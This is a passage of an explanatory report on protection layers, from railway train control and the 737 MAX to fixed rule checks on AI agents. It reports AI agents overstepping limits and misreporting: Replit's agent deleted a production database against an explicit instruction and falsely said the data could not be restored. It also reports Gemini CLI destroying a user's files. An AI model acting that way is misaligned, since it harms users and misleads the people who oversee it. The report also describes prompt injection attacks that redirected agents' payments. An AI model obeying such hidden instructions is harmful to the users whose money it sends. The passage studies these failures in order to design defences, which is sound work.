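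Procedures also failed. The dispatcher, who was handling at least ten trains, knew about the defective signals and authorised the first train to proceed with caution. The official report, quoted in Han (2012), attributed the accident to "serious design flaws" in the train control system, inadequate safety procedures and a poor emergency response. The government held 54 people responsible. That summer it also lowered speeds on the high-speed network, which shortens braking distances but does not correct a signal that wrongly shows green.

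### Brakes that do less than the calculation assumes

Suppose the train from the earlier examples is running at 202 km/h, 3,000 metres from its limit. The equipment assumes a deceleration of 0.556 m/s², but the rails are slippery and the train achieves only 0.4. With a two-second delay, it needs

56.1 × 2 + 56.1²/(2 × 0.4) ≈ 4,050 m

The train therefore passes the limit at about 104 km/h and stops about 1,050 metres beyond it. To stop 50 metres short of the limit on such rails, it would have needed to be going no faster than 172 km/h when it was 3,000 metres away.

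The equipment can measure a shortfall in braking as it happens, but can't correct it once the brakes are fully on. The separate emergency unit in ATC-NS adds little protection in this case, because both units depend on the same grip between the wheels and the rails.

On 21 February 1973, an empty Tokaido Shinkansen train leaving the Torikai depot near Osaka ran past the point where ATC required it to stop before the main line, and it derailed. The usual explanation is that the wheels slid on oil that the railway put on the rails to reduce wear. With the illustrative values, a train at 30 km/h stops in about 80 metres, but it would need about 360 if oil cut its deceleration to 0.1 m/s². The remedy is to keep oil off the running surface and leave more room before the junction, because a braking calculation cannot allow for a loss of grip that nobody has measured.

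A more recent accident happened in Wales on a line equipped with ETCS, the European system that Platzer and Quesel modelled. In October 2024, a train was due to stop in a passing loop at Talerddig to let another train pass on the single track. The stopping point was correct, but the train's wheels slid, and it ran out of the loop and hit the other train about 900 metres further on. One passenger died. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found blocked hoses in the equipment that should have dropped sand on the rails to improve grip.

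Drivers often brake early and gently when they expect slippery rails, which leaves some braking in reserve. A learned controller rewarded in training for saving time would tend to stay close to the braking curve, so it would need the full assumed deceleration more often. The railway would then rely more heavily on the same protection layer.

### A bend without supervision

On 25 April 2005, a commuter train overturned on a bend with a 70 km/h limit near Amagasaki, west of Osaka, killing 106 passengers and the driver. Railway Gazette at first reported the train's speed as 126 km/h, but investigators later put it at about 116. The sideways force in a bend grows with the square of the speed, so it was about 2.7 times as great as it would have been at the limit.

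The line had an automatic train stop for red signals, but no equipment checked the train's speed on the approach to this bend. With the illustrative values used earlier, a simple braking curve starting about 660 metres before the bend would have slowed a train from 116 to 70 km/h by the time it reached the bend.

In *朝向未來實現鐵路安全之路*, a review nearly 16 years after the accident, the operator, JR West, asks why it did not install train stop equipment at the bend sooner. It also questions a timetable that left too little time to recover from delays, and crew training and management that people saw as punitive. JR West calls the derailment an organisational accident. The timetable and the fear of punishment made speeding more likely at a bend where no equipment would slow the train.

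Japan's transport ministry afterwards required railways to install speed checks at sharp bends. This kind of failure is relatively easy to fix on a railway, because the bends are on a map and an engineer can work through them one by one. The same remedy is much less useful where nobody can list the hazards.

### Running after the protection has failed

When a protection system fails safely, it stops the trains, and people then have to get them moving again. In October 2026, a high-speed train run by the Spanish state operator Renfe hit a stationary train run by the private operator Iryo near Urda, in the province of Toledo. González (2026) reports in *Double failure revealed in Toledo train disaster* that Renfe confirmed its train had permission to proceed after LZB, the cable-based train protection, had failed. Euronews' *Primer informe de Urda* (2026) describes the first technical findings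 as a "chain" of failures, with 63 kilometres without protection. The investigation is at an early stage, and these findings may change.

Control staff also wrongly told another driver to run at normal speed, but the driver refused (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026, *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track*). A controller, in this case the driver, can therefore be the last safeguard against errors by the people and equipment meant to protect it. A learned controller trained only with correct permissions would have been unlikely to reject this one.

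While the protection is off, no proof limits the controller's behaviour, so the train must run slowly enough for someone to stop it within the distance they can see. With the illustrative values, a train at 300 km/h needs about 6.4 kilometres to stop. Equipment on the train can enforce a low speed limit even without contact with the ground. The Washington metro did this for manually driven trains without speed commands, which could proceed with permission but at no more than 14 mph. A learned controller needs a similar rule, because any protection layer will sometimes be out of service.

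### A broken rail on a protected line

On 18 January 2026, nine months before the Urda collision, an Iryo high-speed train bound for Madrid derailed at Adamuz, in Andalusia, Spain, on a line with train protection. It crossed onto the opposite track and hit an oncoming Renfe train. Blasco and Blackburn (2026) report in *Railway track broke day before train accident that killed 46* that 150 people were injured. The Adamuz and Urda accidents together killed 115 people, according to El Español's *La AITAT ya analiza fórmulas para mejorar la seguridad interior* (2026).

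Spain's rail accident commission, CIAF, suspected from the start that the rail had broken before the train arrived. It found notches on the wheels of three carriages, in a uniform pattern consistent with an impact on the head of the rail, the part that wheels run on. The rail broke at a weld. RTVE's *Los peritos apuntan a la rotura de la soldadura como principal causa* (2026) reports that in November, court-appointed experts named a badly made weld, settling ground and dynamic effects as the most likely combination of causes.

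Spain's Civil Guard dates the break to 9:46 pm the previous evening, when the signalling system recorded a change in the track circuit's voltage. Blasco and Blackburn report that the system had no automatic alert for such a change "due to the lack of reliability". No alarm followed, so trains could run over the broken rail for about 22 hours.

Track circuits are installed to detect trains, but they can also detect a broken rail if the break interrupts the current. If the broken ends still touch, or the current takes another path, the section still reads as clear. Adif, which manages the Spanish network, has acknowledged 44 clean breaks on its high-speed lines since 2017. Track circuits detected 18 of them (41%), according to Alba's *Investigadores del accidente de Adamuz concluyen que no hay un sistema* (2026). Diario de Navarra's *Adif sabía que había riesgo "catastrófico" de que el sistema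 no detectara* (2026) reports that Adif received a written warning in 2024 about a "catastrophic" risk that the system would miss broken rails.

Braking curves are not designed for this danger. The track ahead was free of trains, so a correct speed limit would still have let the Iryo train run onto the broken rail. The protection system could do little to help the Renfe train either, because a train at 200 km/h needs almost three kilometres to stop and the Iryo train came across its path without warning.

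*Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) reports that the investigators believe better detection would "in all probability" have prevented the derailment. Their first recommendation, issued before they finished their report, calls for ways to detect a break after one train passes and before the next arrives, according to El Español's *La AITAT cree que el choque de Adamuz fue por una rotura* (2026). They also concluded that no existing system guarantees such detection.

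Turning on an unreliable alarm also has drawbacks, as the 8,000 weekly alarms in Washington show. Rather than ignore a doubtful reading or stop the line, a railway could send the next train through slowly and have someone inspect the rail. Whether that is practical depends on how often the voltage changes for harmless reasons.

### When stopping was the wrong act

On 6 November 1972, the dining car of a night express caught fire inside Japan's 13.9-kilometre Hokuriku Tunnel. The crew stopped the train, as the rules required. It could not restart, smoke filled the tunnel, and 30 people died.

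Three years earlier, another express had caught fire in the same tunnel. Its driver ignored the rule and drove out into the open, where firefighters could reach the train. Everyone survived, but the railway disciplined the driver for breaking the rule.

After the Mikawashima collision of 1962, in which another train hit the wreckage and passengers on the track, Japanese National Railways taught its staff to stop trains when they suspected danger. This is the right response to a possible obstacle ahead, but not to a fire on board in a long tunnel, which a train at 60 km/h can cross in about 14 minutes. After the 1972 tunnel fire, the railway set fire to test trains to study how long they could keep running, and changed the rule so that a burning train continues to the end of the tunnel.

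People made the decision to stop in 1972, but automatic protection also assumes that stopping is safe. Designers can build in some exceptions. Watanabe's prototype drew braking curves that kept trains from stopping at the breaks between power supply areas, and the same method could keep them from stopping in tunnels during normal operation. A fire is harder to handle because the equipment would have to detect it, and the train ahead may be blocking the way out. Even on a railway, the safe state depends on the danger, so a protection layer with only one response needs a fairly complete list of situations in which that response is harmful.

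### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS caused the danger by intervening when it should not have. Boeing added it to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It followed handwritten rules and had no learned components.

The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use wrongly indicated a steep angle soon after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it up, and MCAS pushed it down again. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

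MCAS had a great deal of power for a function that based each decision on so little evidence. It could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with only 0.6 degrees in an early version. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches, MCAS could repeat it five seconds later, and could keep doing so as long as the sensor reading was wrong. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond correctly, although the faulty sensor also set off other warnings that divided their attention.

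Boeing's revised version compares the readings from both sensors and does nothing if they differ too much. It acts only once for each steep-angle event, and it can't push the nose down further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

Like Auto GCAS, the revised MCAS does not intervene when its readings are doubtful, because an aircraft near the ground has no response as harmless as stopping is for a train.

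This solution is less attractive for a learned controller. Boeing could return some authority to the pilots because there was good reason to trust them. If nobody trusts the controller, a protection layer that switches off whenever its sensors disagree leaves the system unprotected unless another backup takes over. The designers then need better sensors or a less harmful intervention. If neither is possible, a fixed override may move the risk from the controller to the protection layer without reducing it.

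### Failures and successes that nobody investigates

Accident reports do not cover trains that ATC stopped in time. After the Amagasaki derailment, the driver of an express on the opposite track saw an abnormal signal and stopped about 100 metres from the wreckage, according to Railway Gazette. This stop is on record only because of the derailment. Two systems that each failed once could have identical accident reports, even if one had prevented a single accident and the other 10,000.

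Harmless failures are also missing from accident reports. The faulty circuit at Fort Totten failed under almost every train for five days, and it might have kept failing for much longer if there had been no collision. We therefore can't use these reports to work out what fraction of failures lead to accidents or how often the protection works.

Estimating a failure rate requires counting cases whether or not they led to an accident, as Adif did with its 44 broken rails and the Washington engineers did when they tested their track circuits. The data may already exist. Investigators found from archived data that the Rosslyn circuit had been failing to detect trains since at least 1988, the first year on record.

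## Fixed checks on AI agents doing open-ended tasks

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program reads that text, carries out any command in it, such as a web search or a bank transfer, and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command. These commands are called tool calls. The program is not learned, so it can compare each call with written rules before carrying it out, much as ATC compares a train's speed with the braking curve.

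### Where a fixed check can sit

Suppose an agent pays a small company's bills. A gate between the model and its tools can refuse any transfer to an account that is not on the company's list of suppliers. The bank can also block the agent's login from adding suppliers and cap payments at £2,000 a day. That cap holds even if the company's gate fails, because the bank enforces it on its own computers.

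The company can also run the agent on an isolated computer that holds only copies of the company's files and reaches the network through a single checkpoint. This helps when the agent writes its own programs, since it is hard to tell from a command to run a script what the script will do. Finally, the company can label the payroll file as secret, apply the label to everything copied from it, and refuse to send anything with that label.

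An instruction in the prompt, the text the model reads before it starts, is not a fixed check, because the model may not follow it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a model with 26 billion parameters an airline's written policy and had it serve simulated customers. If every change needs its own confirmation, 66% of the model's 353 tool calls that changed a record broke the policy, most often by acting without the customer's confirmation. If one confirmation may cover several changes announced together, 37% did. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the share was 87% under the stricter rule.

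A second model that reviews each call is not fixed either. Its verdict can differ from one run to the next, and text that misleads the first model may mislead the second. The reviewing model also makes simple mistakes. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, review 159 calls, and it disagreed with a rule-based checker on 77 of them. In 30 of these, the records showed that the model was wrong. For instance, it judged that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. The checker was wrong in three cases, and nearly all the rest depended on how one reads the confirmation clause.

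Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, now include fixed rule engines, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But ordinary users mostly state their limits in plain language and rely on the model to comply. Only people who can program or administer the computer can use the most reliable kinds of enforcement.

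### Rules about single actions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule names an event, the conditions to check when it occurs, and the response. One rule for a simulated household robot stops it before it pours onto anything that is not on a list of things that may get wet. That rule covers 96 of the 250 hazardous situations in the test, and a total of 12 rules covers all 250.

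Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. With them, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. This is a small loss, but the team wrote the rules for these kinds of hazard, so the test doesn't measure how well they handle hazards nobody anticipated. The language also allows a rule to respond by asking the model to examine its own plan, in which case the trigger is fixed but the outcome depends on the model.

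Fixed rules can increase the number of tasks an agent completes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes four short checks for the airline benchmark that Yu and colleagues also used. One check blocks a cancellation unless the booking is eligible based on its fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken. The benchmark's booking system carries out any well-formed command, including forbidden ones, and 78% of the observed failures left a wrong record without any error message.

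GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, completed 42.0% of the tasks with the checks and 29.6% without them. A repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. When the checks refused a command, they returned a reason, so the agent could try something else before damaging the record. The checks added little in a retail benchmark whose tools already enforced their own rules.

Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation check, which intervened 161 times and was right every time. Another check was right in only 5% of its interventions, but a developer who looked only at the overall result would have kept it.

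To avoid needless refusals, Reddy and colleagues let a command through if one of their checks crashes. The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) instead blocks the agent's actions when its rule engine fails. On a railway, only the second design would count as fail-safe. The choice is harder for an agent that is halfway through moving a database, because blocking its next action could leave the move unfinished.

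### Rules for one task at a time

An agent that does many kinds of work needs different permissions for each task. Sending an email is right if the user asked for it, but not if the request was hidden in a message the agent was only supposed to summarise. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a set of rules from the user's request. A typical rule allows a chat message only if the recipient is Alice. An ordinary program then blocks every tool call that the rules don't allow.

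The agent may discover during the task that it needs other tools, so the model can propose new rules. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that the present rules *P* allow. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the proposed rules *P*′ satisfy

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A solver checks each change that a model makes to the agent's rules. Changes that permit nothing new take effect at once. Any other change needs approval, but only 6% of updates did. A hidden instruction therefore cannot widen the agent's permissions unnoticed. But the model also wrote the first set of rules, which the solver does not check. If that set allows payments to anyone, the procedure will not correct it.

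Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, chat, travel and office tasks with hostile instructions hidden in the data. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when the system automatically approved every widening, and to zero when a person reviewed the rules. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3%, according to figures quoted by Yu and colleagues.

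Task completion fell more when Yu and colleagues repeated the banking tests with their smaller model. Attack success dropped from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the completion rate without attacks dropped from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded involved requests to pay a bill that didn't name the account, such as "like last month", so a rule derived from the request couldn't name it either. The exact figures deserve some caution because Yu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system on only 16 tasks. Their explanation seems sound, though, because people often leave out the detail that a rule needs.

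### Following the data

A rule that checks each tool call separately can miss a danger created by an earlier call. In an example from *Tether*, an agent is allowed to send a status report to an outside website, but not the company's inventory. The agent sends the report, copies the inventory into the report, and then runs exactly the same upload command again. A check based only on the command cannot distinguish the second upload from the first.

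Tether labels each file public, internal, sensitive or secret. A copy takes on its source's label, however many intermediate copies there are. The report is therefore labeled sensitive, and the rule against uploading sensitive files blocks the second upload.

To find out what a command does, Tether runs it on a disposable layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network messages at a checkpoint. Tether applies the changes to the real files if the rules allow everything the command did, and discards them otherwise. A railway has no equivalent, because nobody can try out a train's movement and then undo it.

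These recorded requests don't show exactly which data went where. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. Similarly, when the position of the train ahead is uncertain, ATC-NS treats it as being at the near end of its section. Both methods cause some needless stops. For example, a search of the whole disk opens the secret files too, and Tether then blocks later actions even if the agent used nothing from those files.

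The developers replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model reviews the agent's commands.

| Check | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Model as judge, with its usual rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Model as judge, with Tether's rules in writing | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

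The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could follow every action, and the developers had refined the rules using runs from the same benchmarks. According to the developers, 28% of runs on one benchmark and 22% on the other require reading the content. For example, an agent that writes malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about labels. The test also does not show how many fewer tasks an agent would complete under the rules, because a recorded agent cannot try another approach after a refusal.

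Other systems track data differently. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends the method to groups of agents, so that a rule can depend on where one agent got the information it passed to another. CaMeL (2025) works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone, so that untrusted data can't change them. Agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL in its main configuration and 84% without it. Yu and colleagues report losses of 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations.

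### When a model writes the rules

Writing good rules by hand takes a long time. According to *Tether*, specialists needed about five years to develop practical rules for SELinux, a protection system for Linux computers. Companies already have written policies, so letting a model turn them into rules is appealing.

Yu and colleagues built a system that does this. A model reads each clause and proposes rules. Each rule combines a condition from a fixed list with the tools it applies to. One program checks the proposals, and another enforces the rules that pass, without consulting a model. The researchers found structural defects in 37% of the 79 proposals for the airline and 13% of the 53 for a retailer.

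One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have got past the first step. An airline rule would have required the customer's approval just to look up a flight. In a separate run without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger model made some of the same kinds of mistakes.

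The program can find these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools, but a rule that passes this check may still be wrong. In a test with a telephone company's policy, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

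With the surviving rules in force, the share of record-changing calls that broke the company's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed 47.6% of its tasks, up from 39.2%. That gain could be due to chance, although the gains in completing the same task two, three or four times in a row were statistically significant. The retail agent's completion rate hardly changed.

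The checks and the replay both missed one mistake. The airline's policy forbids changing basic economy flights but allows passengers to move to a better cabin, and the model's rule blocked both. The researchers' handwritten rule for their independent checker also blocked both, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal the error. Separately written versions had failed on the same cases in Knight and Leveson's experiment too. Another model found the error by comparing refused calls with the full policy.

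The banking tests show that a rule can work as written and still let an agent send money to the wrong person. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy that allows payments only to people the customer has named or paid before. In 288 attacked runs, the rules stopped every payment to the attacker's account. In eight of those runs, however, the agent redirected the money to someone the customer had paid before. The larger model did this in 11 of 140 runs and sent $41,250 in all, most of it in four instalments of $10,000. A daily limit would have capped the loss without anyone having to define what the customer had asked for.

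In another of the benchmark's settings, the rules also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there were no attacks by 76 percentage points. Many legitimate tasks there require the agent to act on names or addresses that it finds by reading, and the attacks exploit the same behavior.

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for the household robot and report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. On the usual definitions, nearly all of the rules' interventions were justified, but the rules missed about 29% of the hazards. The paper also gives 95.56% as the share of hazardous cases stopped, which doesn't fit the recall figure, so the figures are hard to interpret. The individual errors are clearer. One rule banned all pouring, including watering plants, and another made a simulated car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

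*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* reports from field tests that developers switch off overly strict rules, which can leave nobody protected. Auto GCAS had to avoid the same reaction from pilots. Rules can also be incomplete even if a computer can run them. *ToolGuardian* (2026) makes this point about its own rules and recommends testing them on situations that other people have written.

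### A fixed gate with a panel of models

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, June 2026) accepts that fixed rules cannot determine whether a change to a company's cloud computers makes sense. In its design, an agent submits each change as a structured proposal, with the evidence behind it and the conditions that must remain true. A panel of models with different roles, such as security auditor and backup reviewer, votes on the proposal. Only a fixed gate can make the change, and it first checks that the right panel members signed votes for exactly this proposal in the system's current state.

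Riskier changes need more support. The system first calculates a base risk *R*₀ from the extent of the change, the privileges it needs, how hard it would be to reverse and how sensitive the data are. It then adjusts for uncertainty *U* in the evidence:

*R* = 1 − (1 − *R*₀)(1 − *ηU*)

With invented values of 0.8 for *R*₀ and 0.25 for *ηU*, the risk *R* rises to 0.85. The approving votes, weighted by each model's expertise and past reliability, must reach a threshold that increases with *R*. A confident objection from a critical role, such as the backup reviewer, blocks the change even if the votes reach that threshold.

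| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules alone | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Proposing model reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel's median review time was about 1.5 seconds for low-risk changes and 4.1 seconds for high-risk ones. The comparison somewhat overstates the mixed panel's large advantage over the alternatives. A model that reviews its own proposal is a weak baseline, and the panel of copies used a small model, so its poor result may not be due only to a lack of diversity. The researchers wrote the test cases from templates and labelled them themselves. The test included only 120 unsafe changes, each run five times. Even if the panel had approved none of them, its true rate of approving unsafe changes could still have been 2.5%.

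The result also depends on the models making different mistakes. In He and Yu's simulation, the panel approved 0.1% of unsafe changes if its members failed independently and 8.4% if they always failed together. The gate is as fixed as a braking curve, but it ensures only that the vote followed the procedure, so it will carry out a change that the panel misunderstands and approves.

### Data that agents destroyed

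He and Yu illustrate the danger with an invented agent that needs to free disk space and deletes a folder called "active", which holds the only current backups. Real agents have done similar damage. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. He had told the agent in writing to make no changes. The agent also reported that the data could not be restored, but a rollback restored it.

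A simple fixed rule barring the agent's login from changing the production database would have prevented this. The rule works even if the model follows none of the instructions in its prompt. Soon after the incident, Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation of test and production databases. An agent confined to a test database can still delete it, but no business depends on that copy.

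In the same month, Google's Gemini CLI destroyed a user's files while trying to move them to a new folder. The command to create the folder had failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It then gave each file the same name, so each one overwrote the one before. The files were one person's experiments rather than a company's production data, but the case shows how much a rule's protection depends on its wording. A ban on delete commands would not have helped, because the agent never used one. A rule against moving a file onto an existing one would have preserved every file, and only the first would have been renamed.

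He and Yu use their backup example to argue that fixed rules are not enough, since the agent had permission to run the command. But the storage system could block the deletion of any backup less than 30 days old, whoever requests it, without having to interpret the word "active". The disk would stay full until someone bought more space, which is a much smaller problem than losing the backups.

### When the specification is complete

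In mathematics, a fixed check can cover the whole result. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model, Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that further computer checks confirmed both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines.

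The search was about as open-ended as a task can be, since nobody could have listed in advance the ideas that might work. The specification is short. Every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers, must have a real part of one half. People have to check that the statement in Lean means this and that the definitions behind it are right, but they don't have to understand the proof. Lean also lets an author leave a marked gap in a proof, so the checkers list everything the proof assumes and make sure the list includes no gaps or extra assumptions.

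Proof checking has other advantages that few tasks share. A rejected proof does no harm, so it is safe to have no proof yet. The model can also make unlimited attempts, because a correct proof checker never accepts an invalid proof. Repeated attempts would soon defeat the fallible tests that Wan and colleagues analysed. If the proof checker had a flaw, a long search might find it, which is a good reason to use several independent checkers.

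Even here, the check covers only the finished proof. It doesn't limit what the agents do during the search, such as which files they open or how much computing time they use. Controlling those actions requires permissions, spending limits and an isolated computer, as it does for any other agent.

Most office tasks have complete specifications for only some of their parts. Before a company lets an agent delete an old database, a fixed program can check that every record is also in the new one. The company with the untidy shared drive could let its agent reorganise a copy. A program could then check that every file still exists with the same contents and the same permitted readers, and discard the reorganisation if any file fails this check. This would catch the overwritten report and the exposed list of redundancies, which rules about single commands missed. It would not catch the renamed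 price list, and a person would still have to decide whether the drive was any tidier.

For some work, a program can check almost nothing in this way. If an agent answers customers' complaints, no formula can determine whether a reply is fair. A fixed layer can still cap the refund, restrict it to the card used for the purchase, and block the agent's access to other customers' records, but someone has to read at least a sample of the replies to judge their fairness.

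## What standards require and what researchers dispute

Standards for safety functions in trains, chemical plants and lifts specify how reliable each function must be and how to develop its software. They discourage machine learning inside a safety function but are less restrictive about a learned controller that a conventional safety function supervises. Researchers disagree about whether a similar arrangement could work for much more general AI systems.

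### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for electronic safety functions, and several industries have their own versions. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how much risk each safety function has to remove, and then give each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

| Level | Function in continuous use: less than one dangerous failure in | Function needed at most once a year: fails less often than |
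|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 hours (11 years) | 1 time in 10 |
| 2 | 1 million hours (114 years) | 1 time in 100 |
| 3 | 10 million hours (1,140 years) | 1 time in 1,000 |
| 4 | 100 million hours (11,400 years) | 1 time in 10,000 |

These figures suit hardware, whose parts fail at rates that engineers can estimate. Software doesn't wear out, but a program with a mistake fails every time the same situation arises, and nobody can calculate in advance how often that will be. The standards therefore prescribe development methods for software, with stricter ones at higher levels. A program's SIL 4 rating describes how people developed and checked it, not a measured failure rate. Measuring that rate would take about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure.

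The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for engineers from the chip maker Analog Devices, interprets it as advising against AI above level 1 and as neutral at level 1. The entry behind this advice may be narrower, since the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists it as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which seems to mean programs that correct faults, not every use of a trained model. The entry is under review.

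The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting on its first part ended on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

### The European railway standard

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), or EN 50716, covers software for signalling and trains in Europe. Countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. EN 50716 doesn't govern ATC-NS, but it covers European equipment that does the same job. Below safety integrity levels 1 to 4, it has a level called Basic Integrity for software whose failure carries the least risk.

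| Method | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests on each software component | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Formal proof | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Separately written programs for the same task | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Safety bag, as in the Elektra interlocking | Recommended | Recommended |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | Not recommended | Not recommended |

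A developer can still use machine learning where CENELEC lists it as "not recommended", but must record the reasons, which an assessor may accept. At Basic Integrity, CENELEC makes no recommendation for or against it.

CENELEC bases its caution on four unsolved problems. Training data may leave out situations that later occur in service. Testers can't tell how much of a trained program their tests have covered. They also can't easily confirm that the program has learned the intended function. Finally, a tiny change in a picture can completely change how the program classifies it. All four concern what engineers can demonstrate, not how often learned components have failed, so a learned component could be more reliable than a conventional one and still not satisfy the standard.

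*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the UK-based Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), describes the same gap and concludes that developers need other kinds of safety argument. In Britain, they can argue from first principles where no standard applies. But the IET adds that engineers have not yet agreed on good safety practice for AI.

Putting a learned controller behind a conventional protection layer avoids much of this difficulty, because each function has its own safety integrity level, which depends partly on what other systems do. If level 4 train protection keeps a train within its limits, the driving function may need only Basic Integrity, where CENELEC does not discourage machine learning. Railways already treat automatic driving equipment in much this way. This argument applies only to the dangers that the protection layer covers.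 A learned driver that also controlled the doors could open them on the wrong side of the train, so the railway would need another safety function to prevent that.

At levels 3 and 4, CENELEC lets developers prove a component correct instead of analysing its code in other ways, but they must still run tests. According to the standard's introduction, nobody yet knows how to prove that a fairly complex safety program is free of mistakes, particularly mistakes in its specification.

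CENELEC's draft amendment, *Railway Applications* (2026), adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. CENELEC considers standards for checking AI in safety-critical railway systems too immature to justify less restrictive rules. It plans to clarify that the advice against machine learning mainly concerns the design of safety functions and doesn't strictly apply to development tools. An engineer could then use a language model to draft code for a braking calculation, as long as the code met the usual requirements.

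### A conventional supervisor over an AI component

ISO/IEC TR 5469 directly addresses the use of conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, but it provides information and sets no requirements. It proposes an example scheme that classifies AI by what it does and by whether engineers have adequate methods for assessing it. The scheme's table leaves out AI that already fits existing standards.

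| Role of the AI | Extra methods can make up for what existing standards lack | No adequate methods are known |
|---|---|---|
| Makes decisions within a safety function | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No known way to reduce the risk enough |
| Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No known way to reduce the risk enough |
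| Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | Existing standards | Existing standards |

A railway could place a learned train driver behind ATC in the bottom row only if the protection met its target however often the driver relied on it. One of ISO/IEC's examples of an indirect effect is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a driver's habits change this. Suppose slippery rails, or some other passing condition, defeat the protection one time in 10,000. The protection would fail about once in 10,000 years if a driver needed it once a year, but about once in three years if a learned driver needed it ten times a day.

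The distinction also matters for retraining. ISO/IEC's scheme allows AI to keep learning in service only if it cannot affect the safety function.

ISO/IEC describes several designs for the supervisor. In one, a monitor detects unsafe conditions and switches to a conventional backup, as in Simplex. In another, a conventional supervisor confines the AI to a safe range of actions. If that range is too simple, the AI does little more than imitate the limiter, which leaves little reason to use it. Fixed limits on each command don't suit moving machines, because the same command can be safe in one state and dangerous in another. A train can safely apply full power with ten clear kilometres ahead, but not when it is close to an occupied section. ISO/IEC suggests barrier functions for such machines.

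The monitor may use AI, but the developers then have to justify its independence from the component it monitors. Two neural networks trained on the same data could easily miss the same obstacle.

Standards bodies are now turning this material into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project description from the German standards institute, says the scope of the first part of the specification TS 22440 includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. For AI that needs extra methods, draft wording from BSI, the British standards body, applies the new IEC 61508 only in combination with TS 22440.

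### Government advice on industrial control

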